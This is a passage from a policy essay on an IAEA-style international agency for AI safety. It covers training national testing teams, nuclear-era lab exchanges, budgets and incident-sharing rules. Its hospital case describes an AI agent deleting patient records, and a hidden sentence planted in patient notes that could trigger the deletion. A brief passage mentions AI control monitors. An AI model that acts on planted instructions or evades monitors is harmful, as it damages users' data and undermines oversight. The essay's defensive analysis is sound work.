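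Regional centres cost the most but meet needs that the other forms do not. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes an African institute for research, testing and training, and notes that Kenya was the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes. Such a centre could build tests in African languages, which visiting specialists from London could not easily do. It could also train teachers. *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, reports that an African network of about 40 academic institutions has already trained teachers from 11 countries. At the same Shanghai forum in July 2026, a Cambodian researcher said that one of the main bottlenecks was the difficulty of producing good local teaching material quickly.

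After training, a team keeps its skill only if it has regular work. A government could require its team to test every AI system that a ministry was about to buy, and neighbouring teams could test the same model each year and compare results. Time for study also helps. The British institute, AISI, sets aside five days for learning and pays for conferences, even though its staff work on these problems every day. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls short-term support unsustainable for the least-developed regions and recommends long-term programmes like those of the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) goes further, recommending research centres at local universities, fellowships and local think tanks where a country could find its next experts.

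None of this is easy to measure. The training criteria in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cover whether a country offers courses at home, runs or funds them for others, publishes guidance and tools, and keeps all this up to date. A country could meet all of these criteria without producing any competent evaluators. The agency could do better at small expense by testing fellows a year after they return, using the same kind of practical test they took to get in.

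### Why people have to move

A set of evaluations is software, and the agency could send it to 60 governments in an afternoon. The reason to pay for travel and office space as well is to pass on tacit knowledge, and most of the evidence for doing so comes from nuclear weapons. Written instructions helped Iraqi centrifuge scientists, who used a 1960 report by the engineer Gernot Zippe, but the Physics Today article that describes this concludes that tacit knowledge passes best in person. *Tacit Knowledge as Factor*, an article from the US Central Intelligence Agency, estimates that a secret weapons programme without such knowledge would probably not stop, but would fail more often at the start, spend more on trial and error and take longer. A government that tried to learn AI testing from documents alone could expect much the same, and the models would have changed by the time it succeeded.

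The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applied this idea to safety methods in a 2024 article, *Keep Your Enemies Safer*. A nuclear state may want its rival's weapons to be secure against theft and accidents, without revealing its own designs or making those weapons more effective. It can share a simple safety device just by describing the idea. But a complex device has to fit the weapon around it, so engineers from both sides must discuss details and judge what the other side is missing and what to hold back. They can do this only if they already know and trust each other. Technical cooperation is therefore "crucial to building the trust for scientists to transfer tacit knowledge" (quoted by the interviewer in Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*).

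Ding's four cases all concern American help, and several involve permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. In the early 1960s the locks were simple, and the United States let the Soviet Union know how they worked. By the 1990s they were complex, but American and Russian scientists, who had worked together before, cooperated on systems connected to the warheads themselves. China, whose scientists had no comparable history with the Americans, asked for help with locks and did not get it. The United States also had no long record of joint work with Pakistan. After 2001 it helped Pakistan guard its arsenal but withheld the advanced locks.

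One detail of the Chinese case doesn't fit the theory well. In the early 1990s, according to a former Los Alamos employee, Chinese scientists asked for help with older locks. Ding's argument suggests that these should have been easy to share. The strategist Thomas Schelling thought that a 12-year-old who had the concept could grasp the mechanics of the early ones in minutes. The United States still refused, probably because of American opinion of China after the Tiananmen killings of 1989 rather than any lack of tacit knowledge. With four cases and a single donor, it is hard to separate the effect of friendship between scientists from the effect of friendlier politics. The evidence is good enough to show that working relationships help with complex methods, but they do not guarantee a transfer.

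AI testing is also easier to write down than weapons engineering, because a laboratory can hand over a complete evaluation, unlike a centrifuge, as working code. The judgement involved can't be written down, but three months of working beside a good tester may be enough to learn a useful amount of it.

### The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

The nuclear exchanges are an example of such training between governments that distrust each other. From 1994, scientists from American weapons laboratories met Chinese colleagues to discuss how to guard and account for nuclear material. After two planning meetings, Sandia National Laboratories ran a two-week workshop in Beijing in March 1997 on protecting storage sites. At a workshop in 1998, the Americans taught the Chinese scientists where to place gauges, cameras and alarms, but did not install any at actual storage sites. The two sides also wrote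 a glossary, because even basic terms caused confusion.

They then built a model storage site in Beijing. The Americans supplied cameras, metal detectors, encrypted locks and a barcode system, while the Chinese supplied the building, the fence and instruments for detecting nuclear material. The next step would have been to use the same methods at a working fuel factory. An AI agency could follow this sequence closely by first agreeing on terms, then teaching the method, practising on a harmless copy, and finally moving to a real system.

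Both governments took care to protect secrets. Committees approved the topics and participants in advance. The American side checked the visitors' backgrounds, briefed its own scientists on awkward questions, and decided which parts of the laboratories they could enter. When Sandia proposed a joint experiment on detecting underground tests, the Chinese institute believed to run the country's test site declined because it feared the data would reveal the size of past explosions.

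The exchange ended for political reasons. In 1999 a US congressional committee led by Christopher Cox alleged that China had used such contacts to steal weapons designs. Later assessments contradicted many of the committee's main claims, and the public record does not show that the exchange enabled serious espionage. The project at the fuel factory never took place, and analysts believe China still lacks many parts of a modern system for monitoring its nuclear material.

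A parallel exchange with Russia lasted from 1994 to 2005 and went deeper. The Americans helped Russian scientists build an automated system that tracked the location and condition of warheads. They often helped by telling the Russians which approaches would fail, without describing what they had built themselves. The two sides also developed a device that measured a warhead's radiation but displayed only yes or no answers to questions agreed beforehand. They demonstrated it at Los Alamos in 2000, but no treaty inspection ever used it.

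Telling colleagues which approaches have failed would work well in AI too. A company specialist could save a foreign institute months of work while revealing little about the company's own model. The nuclear scientists made the most progress on preventing theft by outsiders, which every government involved feared. For AI, the nearest equivalent is probably the misuse of widely available models by criminals or terrorists. An American and a Chinese expert could study that together without either country giving access to its most advanced systems.

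### How the training could fail

The most likely failure is that companies will hire the trainees away. Google DeepMind gained about 12 research and advanced-engineering staff for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the data firm Zeki reported by Fortune (2026). Anthropic gained 22 for each one it lost in 2025. If DeepMind has trouble keeping people, a ministry of communications will have more. Even the British government, which pays well by public standards, makes most offers for one post between £65,000 and £145,000, plus a pension contribution of almost 29 per cent of base salary, according to ResumeGeni's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*.

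The usual remedy is a bond, under which the fellow works at home for two years or repays the cost. But a company that badly wanted her could pay the $45,000. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* recommends better funding and a sense of civic purpose for keeping AI talent at home. These incentives may work better on a mid-career official with a family in Accra than on a 24-year-old programmer. Training a team also helps, because the office can then stay open if one person resigns. Some departures are a smaller loss to the country than they seem, since a former fellow who moves to a local bank or university can still teach and give advice by phone.

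Courses also go out of date. *Reflections on AISI*, a personal account by a researcher who left DeepMind, describes the start of the British institute's work on AI control, which means preventing a model from doing harm even if it tries. No developer had such defences in place at the time, so the researchers simulated them in games between attackers and defenders. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind. A course from the earlier period would have taught students to simulate defences that they should now study in use. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, said that what keeps her up at night is how fast the technology moves compared with governments, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

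The agency could keep its training useful for longer by teaching subjects that change slowly, especially statistics and experimental design, and by replacing the examples every few months. Former fellows would need the new material too. The agency could share some of it at almost no cost through a monthly call in which one national team presents a test that went wrong.

Travel restrictions are harder to overcome. Since 1 January 2026 the United States has suspended visitor, student and exchange visas, with some exceptions, for nationals of 19 countries. They include Nigeria, Senegal, Tanzania, Zambia and two Caribbean states near Barbados, according to the US State Department's *Suspension of Visa Issuance to Foreign Nationals*. Other countries face a full ban, and the American Institute of Physics (AIP) notes that the restrictions have no end date. Citizens of these countries are practically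 unable to train in American laboratories.

Fellows who could enter the country might still find their host hesitant to take them. The American AI safety institute, CAISI, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where managers told staff in early 2026 that foreign researchers could stay for only three years. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) describes scientists who expected to lose knowledge and, in one case, the use of an experiment that a foreign colleague had spent years building. Sources told the Boulder Reporting Lab that managers later dropped the deadline, but some researchers were leaving anyway. Rahman's *Judge Strikes Down Trump's New Visa Limit on Foreign Students* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge struck down a separate rule that would have limited most student and exchange visits to four years.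 Neither limit would have shortened a three-month fellowship, but laboratory managers who don't know next year's rules will hesitate to promise places.

China restricts foreign travel by the AI experts who would do the teaching. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg in May 2026 that leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to go abroad (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). Earlier warnings against travel to the United States reflected fears that researchers would leak technical information or that American authorities would detain executives, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. The Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026) reported that by late September the controls also covered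 spouses, children and short private trips.

Rules in force since 15 September also let China bar citizens from leaving if they endanger its "industrial or technological security". In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), a Singapore political scientist points to reports that China has stopped foreigners from leaving too. Such reports might make a government hesitate to send a fellow to Shanghai.

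The agency could work around some of this by holding courses in countries that admit nearly everyone and sending the teachers there. Singapore and Kenya are obvious candidates. Chinese specialists who could not join a visiting team could still teach foreign fellows in China, and the agency could ask the Chinese government to approve a list of instructors for a year at a time. Video calls would replace some of the lost in-person contact, though they work better between people who have already met.

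Any programme that places foreigners in an AI laboratory will raise fears of espionage. The precautions from the 1990s would transfer easily, and AI laboratories could add a useful one by giving each fellow a separate computer with no access to the developer's code. The Cox affair suggests that effective precautions are not enough if outsiders cannot see them. If the agency published its topics, hosts and security rules each year, it could point to them when a politician accused it of training spies.

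Some of the training would also help people build stronger AI systems. Evaluators learn to get the best possible performance out of a model, because a test that underrates it is useless, and companies want the same skill for their products. The satellite organisation Intelsat faced a similar problem from 1964. Its American and British engineers taught other countries to build ground stations, but launches stayed under central control because a launch site could also be used for missiles. The AI agency could similarly teach everyone to run and interpret tests, but restrict the most dangerous ones, such as those for biological weapons, to a few vetted people in secure rooms. Separating safe knowledge from dangerous knowledge is harder for AI, because a technique that improves a model's score on a harmless test often works on a dangerous one too.

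### A five-year plan for 60 states

Suppose the agency wants 60 states to have a team of five each after five years, or 300 people in post. Each trainee takes a short course and then a three-month fellowship. Assume that 10 per cent of each year's intake drop out or never take up the job, and that 15 per cent of the experts in post at the start of a year leave during it. No data exist for teams like these, so both rates are guesses. An intake of 90 a year is then just enough:

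| Year | Start training | Take up a post | Leave their post | In post at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 81 | 0 | 81 |
| 2 | 90 | 81 | 12 | 150 |
| 3 | 90 | 81 | 23 | 208 |
| 4 | 90 | 81 | 31 | 258 |
| 5 | 90 | 81 | 39 | 300 |

The agency would train 450 people to end up with 300, so each state would have to find seven or eight candidates for its five posts. Both numbers are small compared with the 1,098 fellows the IAEA placed in 2024.

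The cost estimate assumes a stipend of $15,000 for the three months. IAPS pays its ordinary fellows that amount and its senior fellows $22,000, according to Prime Progress' *2026 AI Policy Fellowship applications now open, offering $22,000*. Travel, housing and insurance add $10,000, and computing and model access another $10,000. A specialist in the middle of the British pay range costs an employer very roughly $200,000 a year with pension and overheads, so a fifth of that person's time for three months costs $10,000. The short course adds $5,000, bringing the total to $50,000 per trainee.

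| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Courses and fellowships | 90 people at $50,000 | $4.5 million |
| Visiting teams | One visit per state at $50,000 | $3 million |
| Computing and model access at home | $50,000 per state | $3 million |
| Regional centres | Three at $2 million | $6 million |
| Agency staff | 15 people at $200,000 | $3 million |
| Total | | $19.5 million |

Over five years this comes to $97.5 million. Fellowships make up less than a quarter of it, and most of the rest pays for maintaining fellows' skills after they return home. The governments would also have to pay their own teams, which would cost them a combined $12 million a year for 300 people at an assumed salary of $40,000 each.

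The agency may find it harder to secure places for fellows than to secure money. Ninety three-month fellowships a year mean 22 or 23 fellows in training at any time. If no institute took more than three at once, the agency would need eight hosts. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* counts only nine members of the international network with a dedicated institute, and the American institute is closed to many of the candidates. If the hosts could take only 40 fellows in the first year and 80 in the second, the agency would need to place about 102 in each of the remaining three years to reach 300.

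The result depends heavily on how many people leave. If 30 per cent of the experts left each year instead of 15 per cent, the same intake would produce about 225 people, fewer than four per state. Reaching 300 at that rate would take about 120 trainees a year. After the fifth year, keeping the teams at full strength would require 100 new trainees a year rather than 50.

Paying experts to stay would cost more than it saved. A supplement of $20,000 a year for each of the 300 would cost $6 million a year, and even if it cut the leaving rate from 30 to 15 per cent, it would save only $2.5 million a year in training. The reason to pay it is that experts would stay longer, almost seven years on average at a 15 per cent leaving rate compared with little more than three at 30 per cent, and a ministry judging an unfamiliar system would much rather have someone in her sixth year than in her second.

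## How the agency would share information on safe use

A trained team in a small country will see few AI failures firsthand. When a faulty AI system loses patient records at a hospital abroad, the team can protect its own country's hospitals only if someone shares enough detail about the failure to act on. A clause like paragraph A.3 of the IAEA Statute would let the agency share such details, but it would not specify what to share or with whom. Those choices are difficult because information that helps people fix a fault may also help others exploit it.

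### Seven kinds of information

In the table below, "named contacts" are the one or two officials in each member state whom the government has cleared to receive urgent or sensitive warnings.

| Kind | Who holds it | Who gains | Harm if it spreads | Widest sensible audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance for users | Institutes, regulators, developers | Any office that uses AI | Very little, unless the advice is wrong | Public |
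| Evaluation methods | Institutes, developers, universities | National testing teams | Some techniques also make models perform better | Public for most, named contacts for the most sensitive |
| Test questions | Whoever wrote them | National testing teams | Models learn the answers, and a few questions teach dangerous facts | All members, with a public sample |
| Protective measures | Developers, security firms, large users | Organisations that run AI systems | Attackers learn how to get round them | Public for the general design, named contacts for exact settings |
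| Incident and near-miss reports | The user, the supplier, sometimes a regulator | Everyone with a similar system | Loss of privacy, lawsuits, copycat attacks | All members, with a public summary |
| Weaknesses found in a named model | The finder and the developer | The developer, then its customers | Attackers strike before the repair | Developer and named contacts until the repair |
| Safety research that also raises capability | Developers, universities | Safety researchers, and companies building stronger models | Faster progress in dangerous abilities | Decided case by case |

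Publishing test questions can make a test less reliable, even when the questions contain nothing dangerous. If the agency published a set of medical questions in Twi, for example, a later AI model might learn the questions and answers from the internet and score well from memory. The agency could publish 20 of the questions to show what the test is like and keep the other 500 for members' testing teams.

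Sharing evaluation methods poses a different problem, because some of them can also make models more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) discusses the instruction to "think step by step", which testers found made models do much better on many tasks. The instruction is useful in tests, but developers have since built it into some products. A new technique of this kind would have commercial value and perhaps military value. Similarly, training models on people's ratings of their answers, a method from safety research, can improve their performance as well as their behaviour.

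The software industry already has a custom for handling weaknesses like those found in a named model. The finder tells the maker privately, allows a fixed time for repair (often 90 days) and then publishes. This custom works less well for AI because a trick that gets past one company's filters often works on other companies' models too, so several developers need the warning at once. The developer of an open-weight model also can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. For these models, the agency would do better to publish defences that users can put around the model than to wait for a repair that won't reach most downloaded copies.

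Sometimes the result of a test is more sensitive than the method. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) mathematically models states racing to use a dangerous military technology. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win if they are nearly level. In the model, open information makes the race less risky overall, except when a small lead largely determines who wins. The agency could safely publish how well chatbots answer questions about malaria, but ranking American and Chinese models by skill at cyber attack might make a race more dangerous.

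### What rivals could share

If the United States and China both joined, anything the agency sent to all members would reach both rivals. Bucknall and colleagues ask whether a country that works with a rival on a given subject would advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than itself, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

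They apply these criteria to evaluations and three other areas of work. Verification means ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are agreed written practices, and infrastructure is shared software and computing power. Their ratings of the risks are as follows:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival more | Exposes other secrets | Opens a way to do harm |
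|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

The authors conclude that cooperation is easier on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. They do not rank the areas further, and they say governments should not avoid the harder two.

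Protocols are best suited to sharing because writing down what everyone already knows reveals little. The main danger is that governments and companies could use them to favour their own products, as they have done through standards bodies. Verification is also well suited because the parties can agree in advance which facts to check, but it matters least to this agency because checking other states' claims is mostly an inspectorate's job.

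Evaluations, which would take up much of the agency's trainees' time, are in the harder group, but their risks vary widely. A joint test of whether a model can help with a cyber attack may require each side to reveal what it knows about attacks, whereas a test for false or biased answers does not. Bucknall and colleagues also see a particular benefit in working together on tests in many languages, since no country has all the necessary speakers. The software that runs the tests is easier to share than the most sensitive tests. AI safety institutes have already used two such platforms, Inspect from Britain and Moonshot from Singapore, in a joint trial.

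Bucknall and colleagues' ratings are reasoned judgements rather than measurements, and they cover only the risks of cooperation, not its benefits. The ratings also need care when applied to incidents. Bucknall and colleagues count incident standards among the protocols, and agreeing on a blank form is nearly harmless, but a completed form may name a hospital, a product and a way to attack it. The agency could therefore agree on the form with every member quickly, but it would still have to judge each report separately.

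### The nuclear literature database

The IAEA runs several information systems with very different levels of secrecy. Its oldest and most open is the International Nuclear Information System (INIS), founded in 1970 to carry out paragraph A.3. By 2024 it had 132 member countries, 11 member organisations and more than 4.8 million records, about 634,000 of them with full text, according to the IAEA's *INIS FAQs*. Anyone can search it without registering.

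Each member country has a liaison officer who organises the collection of its nuclear literature and prepares the entries. Members submit work that is already published, so they give away few secrets. Roughly three quarters of the IAEA's member states belong to INIS, which suggests that the duty is light, though membership figures do not show how much of its literature each country submits.

In 1970, a physicist in Lagos might have had no way to learn that a Soviet report existed except through the International Nuclear Information System (INIS). AI researchers put most of their papers online for free, so a copy of INIS for AI would largely duplicate existing search engines. The agency would do better to imitate INIS's thesaurus, a list of more than 31,000 standard terms for indexing records, available in eight languages. AI testers in different countries often use one word for several things,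 so a much shorter list, perhaps 300 terms, would make their reports easier to search and compare.

### Reports from reactors

The International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS) collects reports of events at nuclear plants that the public may never hear about. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD group of mostly rich countries, began it in 1978, and the IAEA extended it to all its members with nuclear power in 1983. A national coordinator decides which events at the country's plants would interest others. Each report describes the event, its causes, the repairs and the lessons, and includes standard code words so that engineers can find similar cases.

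Under the original rules, set out in the OECD's *Operation of a Nuclear Power Plant Incident Reporting System*, countries were to send a short report within a month or a detailed one, normally within three. The secretariat then had three working days to forward it. Most reports were marked "Restricted", which let national authorities pass them on for official purposes. A country could instead mark a report "Confidential", so that it went only to people on a fixed list and nobody could pass it on without permission. A country with no reactors could join as an observer and read the reports by promising to contribute if it ever acquired a reactor. The AI agency could make a similar offer to members that have no AI developers, although they would have incidents to report from the start.

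Access still depends on a password and a need to know. *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences* (NEA and IAEA, 2020) argues that this restriction encourages plants to disclose details. The two organisations also decline to compare countries by their number of reports, since that number reflects willingness to report as well as safety. An AI agency that published rankings based on incident counts would soon receive fewer reports.

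Reporting is voluntary. The Convention on Nuclear Safety obliges its parties to collect operating experience and share what is important through existing channels, but the coordinator still judges what counts as important. Countries sent 231 reports in 1985, 63 in 2002 and 77 in 2018. With about 440 power reactors in the world, the recent rate is one report per reactor every five or six years. These figures don't show whether plants had fewer events or coordinators became more selective. GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety* says countries often contribute out of proportion to their number of plants, and attributes this to local organisational problems.

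Even a good report may not change what its readers do. Countries submitted 246 reports from 2015 to 2017, and reviewers found that some described events similar to those of earlier years. The NEA and IAEA infer that nuclear plants had not always put the earlier lessons into practice. This is especially worrying for the AI agency because reactor operators have advantages that a hospital's computer department lacks: long training, a regulator on site or nearby, and decades of practice in reading such reports.

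### The duty to warn

The nuclear rules are stricter for emergencies. Five months after the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). If radioactive material from an accident has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could affect safety there, the state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected. It must give the nature, time and place of the accident, then promptly send what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and the protective measures, with updates. The IAEA passes on the warning. Every party must keep a contact point that answers at any hour. States may also report smaller accidents, but they don't have to.

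By mid-2025 the convention had 135 parties. In the year to June 2025, states shared information on 35 events through the IAEA's emergency platform and submitted 22 ratings on the public scale of nuclear events, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025). The IAEA also held 13 emergency exercises that year, one of which lasted 36 hours. Governments do use the channel, but these figures leave out any events that went unreported, and the IAEA was still working with national authorities to get information sent promptly.

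One well-known probable failure occurred in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, and no government reported a release. A team led by the French scientist Olivier Masson later traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its plants were the source. The amounts reaching other countries were too small to endanger health, so even a government that knew the source could have argued that the convention did not apply.

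Europe at least knew that something had happened, because radiation sets off instruments in neighbouring countries. Today 54 states share their readings through the IAEA. An AI failure inside a company or a ministry emits nothing that other countries can measure, so a state can hide it more easily. The border test would also need replacing, because thousands of customers in dozens of countries may be running the same faulty model, making the fault international before anyone notices it. It would be better to issue an AI warning when the same fault probably exists in systems abroad and could cause serious harm there.

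### AI incident reporting in 2026

Some governments already require reports of AI incidents. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These incidents include injuries that result when someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public has no right to see the reports, but the office is due to publish anonymized summaries every year from 2027.

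Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Since November 2025, China has required fast reporting of major cybersecurity incidents, within an hour for the most important networks. This requirement covers an AI failure only if it is also a cybersecurity incident.

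These schemes were built to inform the governments that run them, and none sends technical accounts to testing teams in other countries, such as one in Accra. Two public collections, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and the AI Incident Database, are open to everyone but rely on news articles, as Bucknall and colleagues note. Both therefore omit near misses that no journalist heard about, although near misses are often the least harmful way to learn.

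The definitions leave gaps too. Suppose an AI system deletes a hospital's records and the staff restore nearly all of them from a backup. Because nobody died, a Californian developer would probably not have to report it. A European hospital might have to report the loss to a privacy regulator as a data breach, usually within 72 hours, but that regulator's job is to protect the patients rather than to warn other users of the software.

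Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, have asked for something closer to the agency. Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called on states to set up national authorities to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body to bring those authorities together. It also called for that body to develop enforcement powers over time. An incident service doesn't need those powers, but it does need a shared definition of an incident and rules on who receives which information. Bucknall and colleagues recommend starting with the same two things.

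### One report, from submission to withdrawal

The hospital case can show how the agency's procedure might work. The hospital uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to tidy its files. A clerk tells it to clear the old ward's duplicates. The agent misinterprets this as an order to clear all the ward's files and deletes 4,000 patient records. Staff recover all but 60 from a backup.

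The country's AI safety institute tests the agent on a copy of the system filled with invented patient records, and the agent repeats the mistake in seven of 50 trials. More seriously, the institute finds that anyone who can write in a patient's notes can add a sentence that makes the agent delete records, so an outsider could cause the same damage on purpose.

The institute submits a short form listing the product and version, the clerk's exact words, the permissions the agent had, the damage, and the likely cause. It marks the parts it considers sensitive and sends the planted sentence separately, encrypted. The treaty determines whether the state must submit anything. The one-month nuclear deadline would be much too slow, because other hospitals may already be giving the same agent the same kind of instruction. A first warning within 24 hours and a full report within two weeks would be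 more useful.

To check accuracy, a second institute repeats the trials. Seven failures in 50 trials is a rate of 14 per cent, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 27 per cent. The developer has five days to point out errors but cannot block the report. The agency sends urgent warnings at once, before these checks, and marks them "unconfirmed".

Before the agency shares a report, an editor removes the names of the patients and the hospital, and the layout of the hospital's network. In a country with three hospitals, the number of beds or the date may be enough to identify the hospital, so the editor makes these approximate. A reviewer with security experience then considers what a stranger could do with the report and everything already public. The reviewer removes the planted sentence but keeps the clerk's instruction, because readers need to know what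 the agent misunderstood to learn from it.

**Audience.** The submitting state should have the last word on details that identify its people and institutions, much as it did with "Confidential" reactor reports. It should not be able to suppress the general lesson once it has submitted the case. The agency then prepares four versions:

| Who receives it | When | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Same day | Exact instruction, planted sentence, version, and logs without patient data |
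| Named contacts | Within 24 hours | Product and version, a warning that outsiders may be able to trigger deletion, and advice to remove the agent's power to delete |
| All members | Within two weeks | The full story without the hospital's name, the trial results, and a harmless test to run on their own systems |
| Public | After the repair, or after 30 days if there is none | A one-page account and a checklist for hospitals |

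The checklist might have hospitals give agents permission to read but not delete, require a person's approval before any bulk change, and keep a backup that the agent can't reach. None of these steps would help an attacker. A named contact whose team needs the planted sentence for its own tests could ask for it and explain why.

The agency would first send each warning to the smallest audience, because it can add recipients later but can't take the information back from people who have read it. It would record who opened the warning and telephone the contacts who didn't. A few times a year, it would also send surprise test messages to check which contact points work, as the IAEA does in its exercises for nuclear accidents.

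**Correction and withdrawal.** If the second institute saw 22 failures in 200 trials (11 per cent), all in versions older than the latest update, the agency would send a corrected report to everyone who had opened the first and keep the old text available with a note. If a technician had deleted the records and blamed the agent, the agency would mark the report as withdrawn and give the reason, but it could not recall the copies. If the planted sentence leaked, the agency would do more good by telling the developer and every hospital it could reach to switch off deletion immediately than by removing the document.

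If 60 members each sent in five reports a year, and each report took five working days to check and edit, the agency would need about seven people working on them full time. That would be nearly half of the 15 staff assumed in the training budget, so an agency of that size would have to hire more people or process only some of the reports.

### Is anything left to share?

A sceptic might argue that all this procedure would achieve very little, because the information that is safe to share is already on the internet and the important information is too dangerous or too valuable to hand over.

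The first half of that objection is nearly right about research papers and general guidance, where the agency could do little more than select and translate. The second half is right about the most dangerous tests. No government will send 60 others its test questions on making a pathogen more infectious, and the agency should not ask for them. At most, the agency could share the conclusion, for example that a model gives a novice real help, and even that may be sensitive between rival governments.

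But much of the information between these extremes is private without being dangerous. Reactor operators have filed more than 4,300 reports in the IRS, and most of what they describe would not help a bomb maker. Plants keep the details from the public largely because outsiders might misread them. Similarly, the most useful parts of the hospital's lesson, the three lines about permissions, approval and backups, could safely be made public, but the hospital and the company that sold the agent both have strong reasons to keep quiet. A restricted channel reduces embarrassment but not the fear of lawsuits. To address that fear, members would need laws preventing courts from using a voluntary report as evidence against the person who filed it.

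AI companies have less reason than reactor operators to share safety information. A nuclear accident anywhere hurts the whole industry, so operators benefit from each other's safety. AI companies compete for the same customers and may gain sales when a competitor fails publicly. The agency should therefore expect more reports from hospitals, ministries and institutes than from developers, and should write its reporting form for people who have never seen a model's code.

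The agency should also expect leaks. If each of 60 members gave ten people a password, 600 people could read the members' reports, and somebody would eventually pass one to a journalist. A sensible rule would be to leave out of the members' version anything that would cause more than embarrassment if a newspaper printed it. The reports would still be useful, because the hospitals that need the warning can act on it without seeing the planted sentence.

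The repeated reactor events suggest a more ordinary failure, in which the people who receive a report change nothing. To check for this, the agency could call 20 hospitals in different member states six months after the hospital warning and ask whether their AI agents can still delete records.

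## What member states would be obliged to do

The agency could telephone 20 hospitals to ask about their AI agents, but the two clauses borrowed from the IAEA Statute would not require the hospitals to answer, or require a government to report the deleted records in the first place. Those duties would have to come from other clauses of the treaty or from agreements made under it.

The value of a duty depends on what counts as fulfilling it. If the treaty obliges governments to make every effort to send a full report within two weeks of an incident, it creates a duty of conduct. A health ministry that wrote to the hospital, sent two reminders and got no reply has fulfilled that duty. If the treaty obliges governments to send the report within two weeks, it creates a duty of result, and the government is in breach on the fifteenth day however hard the ministry tried.

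A duty of conduct can still have force. In 2007 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, because it had done nothing to restrain the Bosnian Serb forces despite its influence over them. Bosnia did not need to prove that Serbian pressure would have worked. Complete inaction is easy for a court to judge, but a government that sends the agency three thin reports a year, all late, has made some effort, and other members would struggle to prove that it could have done more.

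### "May", "should" and "shall"

Under Article X of the IAEA Statute, members "may" offer services, equipment and facilities. Lending an expert is a service, so no member has to do it. Under Article VIII, each member "should" make available information that would, "in the judgement of the member", help the IAEA. A member can therefore withhold information, both because "should" is not binding and because the member decides what would help. Replacing "should" with "shall" would fix only the first problem. A ministry could still decide that none of its failure reports would help, and an outsider could hardly prove that it thought otherwise. An AI treaty would do better to list what members must share, such as any evaluation that led a government to cancel the purchase of an AI system.

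The next paragraph of Article VIII is binding. Each member "shall" give the IAEA "all scientific information developed as a result of assistance" under Article XI. If the AI agency had the same rule and sent two specialists to help Ghana's communications ministry write a test for chatbots in Twi, Ghana would have to give the agency the test and its results. It would not have to share a test that its own universities had written without the agency's help.

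If an AI treaty copied this rule, most of the duties would fall on the countries with the least to share. The United States and China would rarely ask the agency for help, so they would rarely owe it anything. The treaty could correct part of this imbalance by treating a fellowship as assistance to the host as well as to the fellow's own country, since the host gets three months of a capable person's work. A British institute that hosted a fellow would then owe the agency whatever the institute and the fellow had produced together.

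Article XI concerns projects for which a member requests "materials, services, equipment, and facilities" and does not mention training. Lawyers could argue either way about whether a two-week course counts as a service. An AI treaty could avoid this argument by explicitly naming courses, fellowships and expert visits.

A government requesting an Article XI project from the IAEA must explain the project's purpose and extent. The IAEA may send someone to examine the plans on site. Before approving the project, the Board must consider whether the money, technical staff and safety standards are adequate. The two sides then sign an agreement in which the recipient promises not to use the help for any military purpose and accepts the relevant safeguards. The agreement must also cover disputes and rights to any inventions. An AI agency would benefit from settling ownership in advance too, since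 a company might want to sell a test that a fellow and her hosts wrote together.

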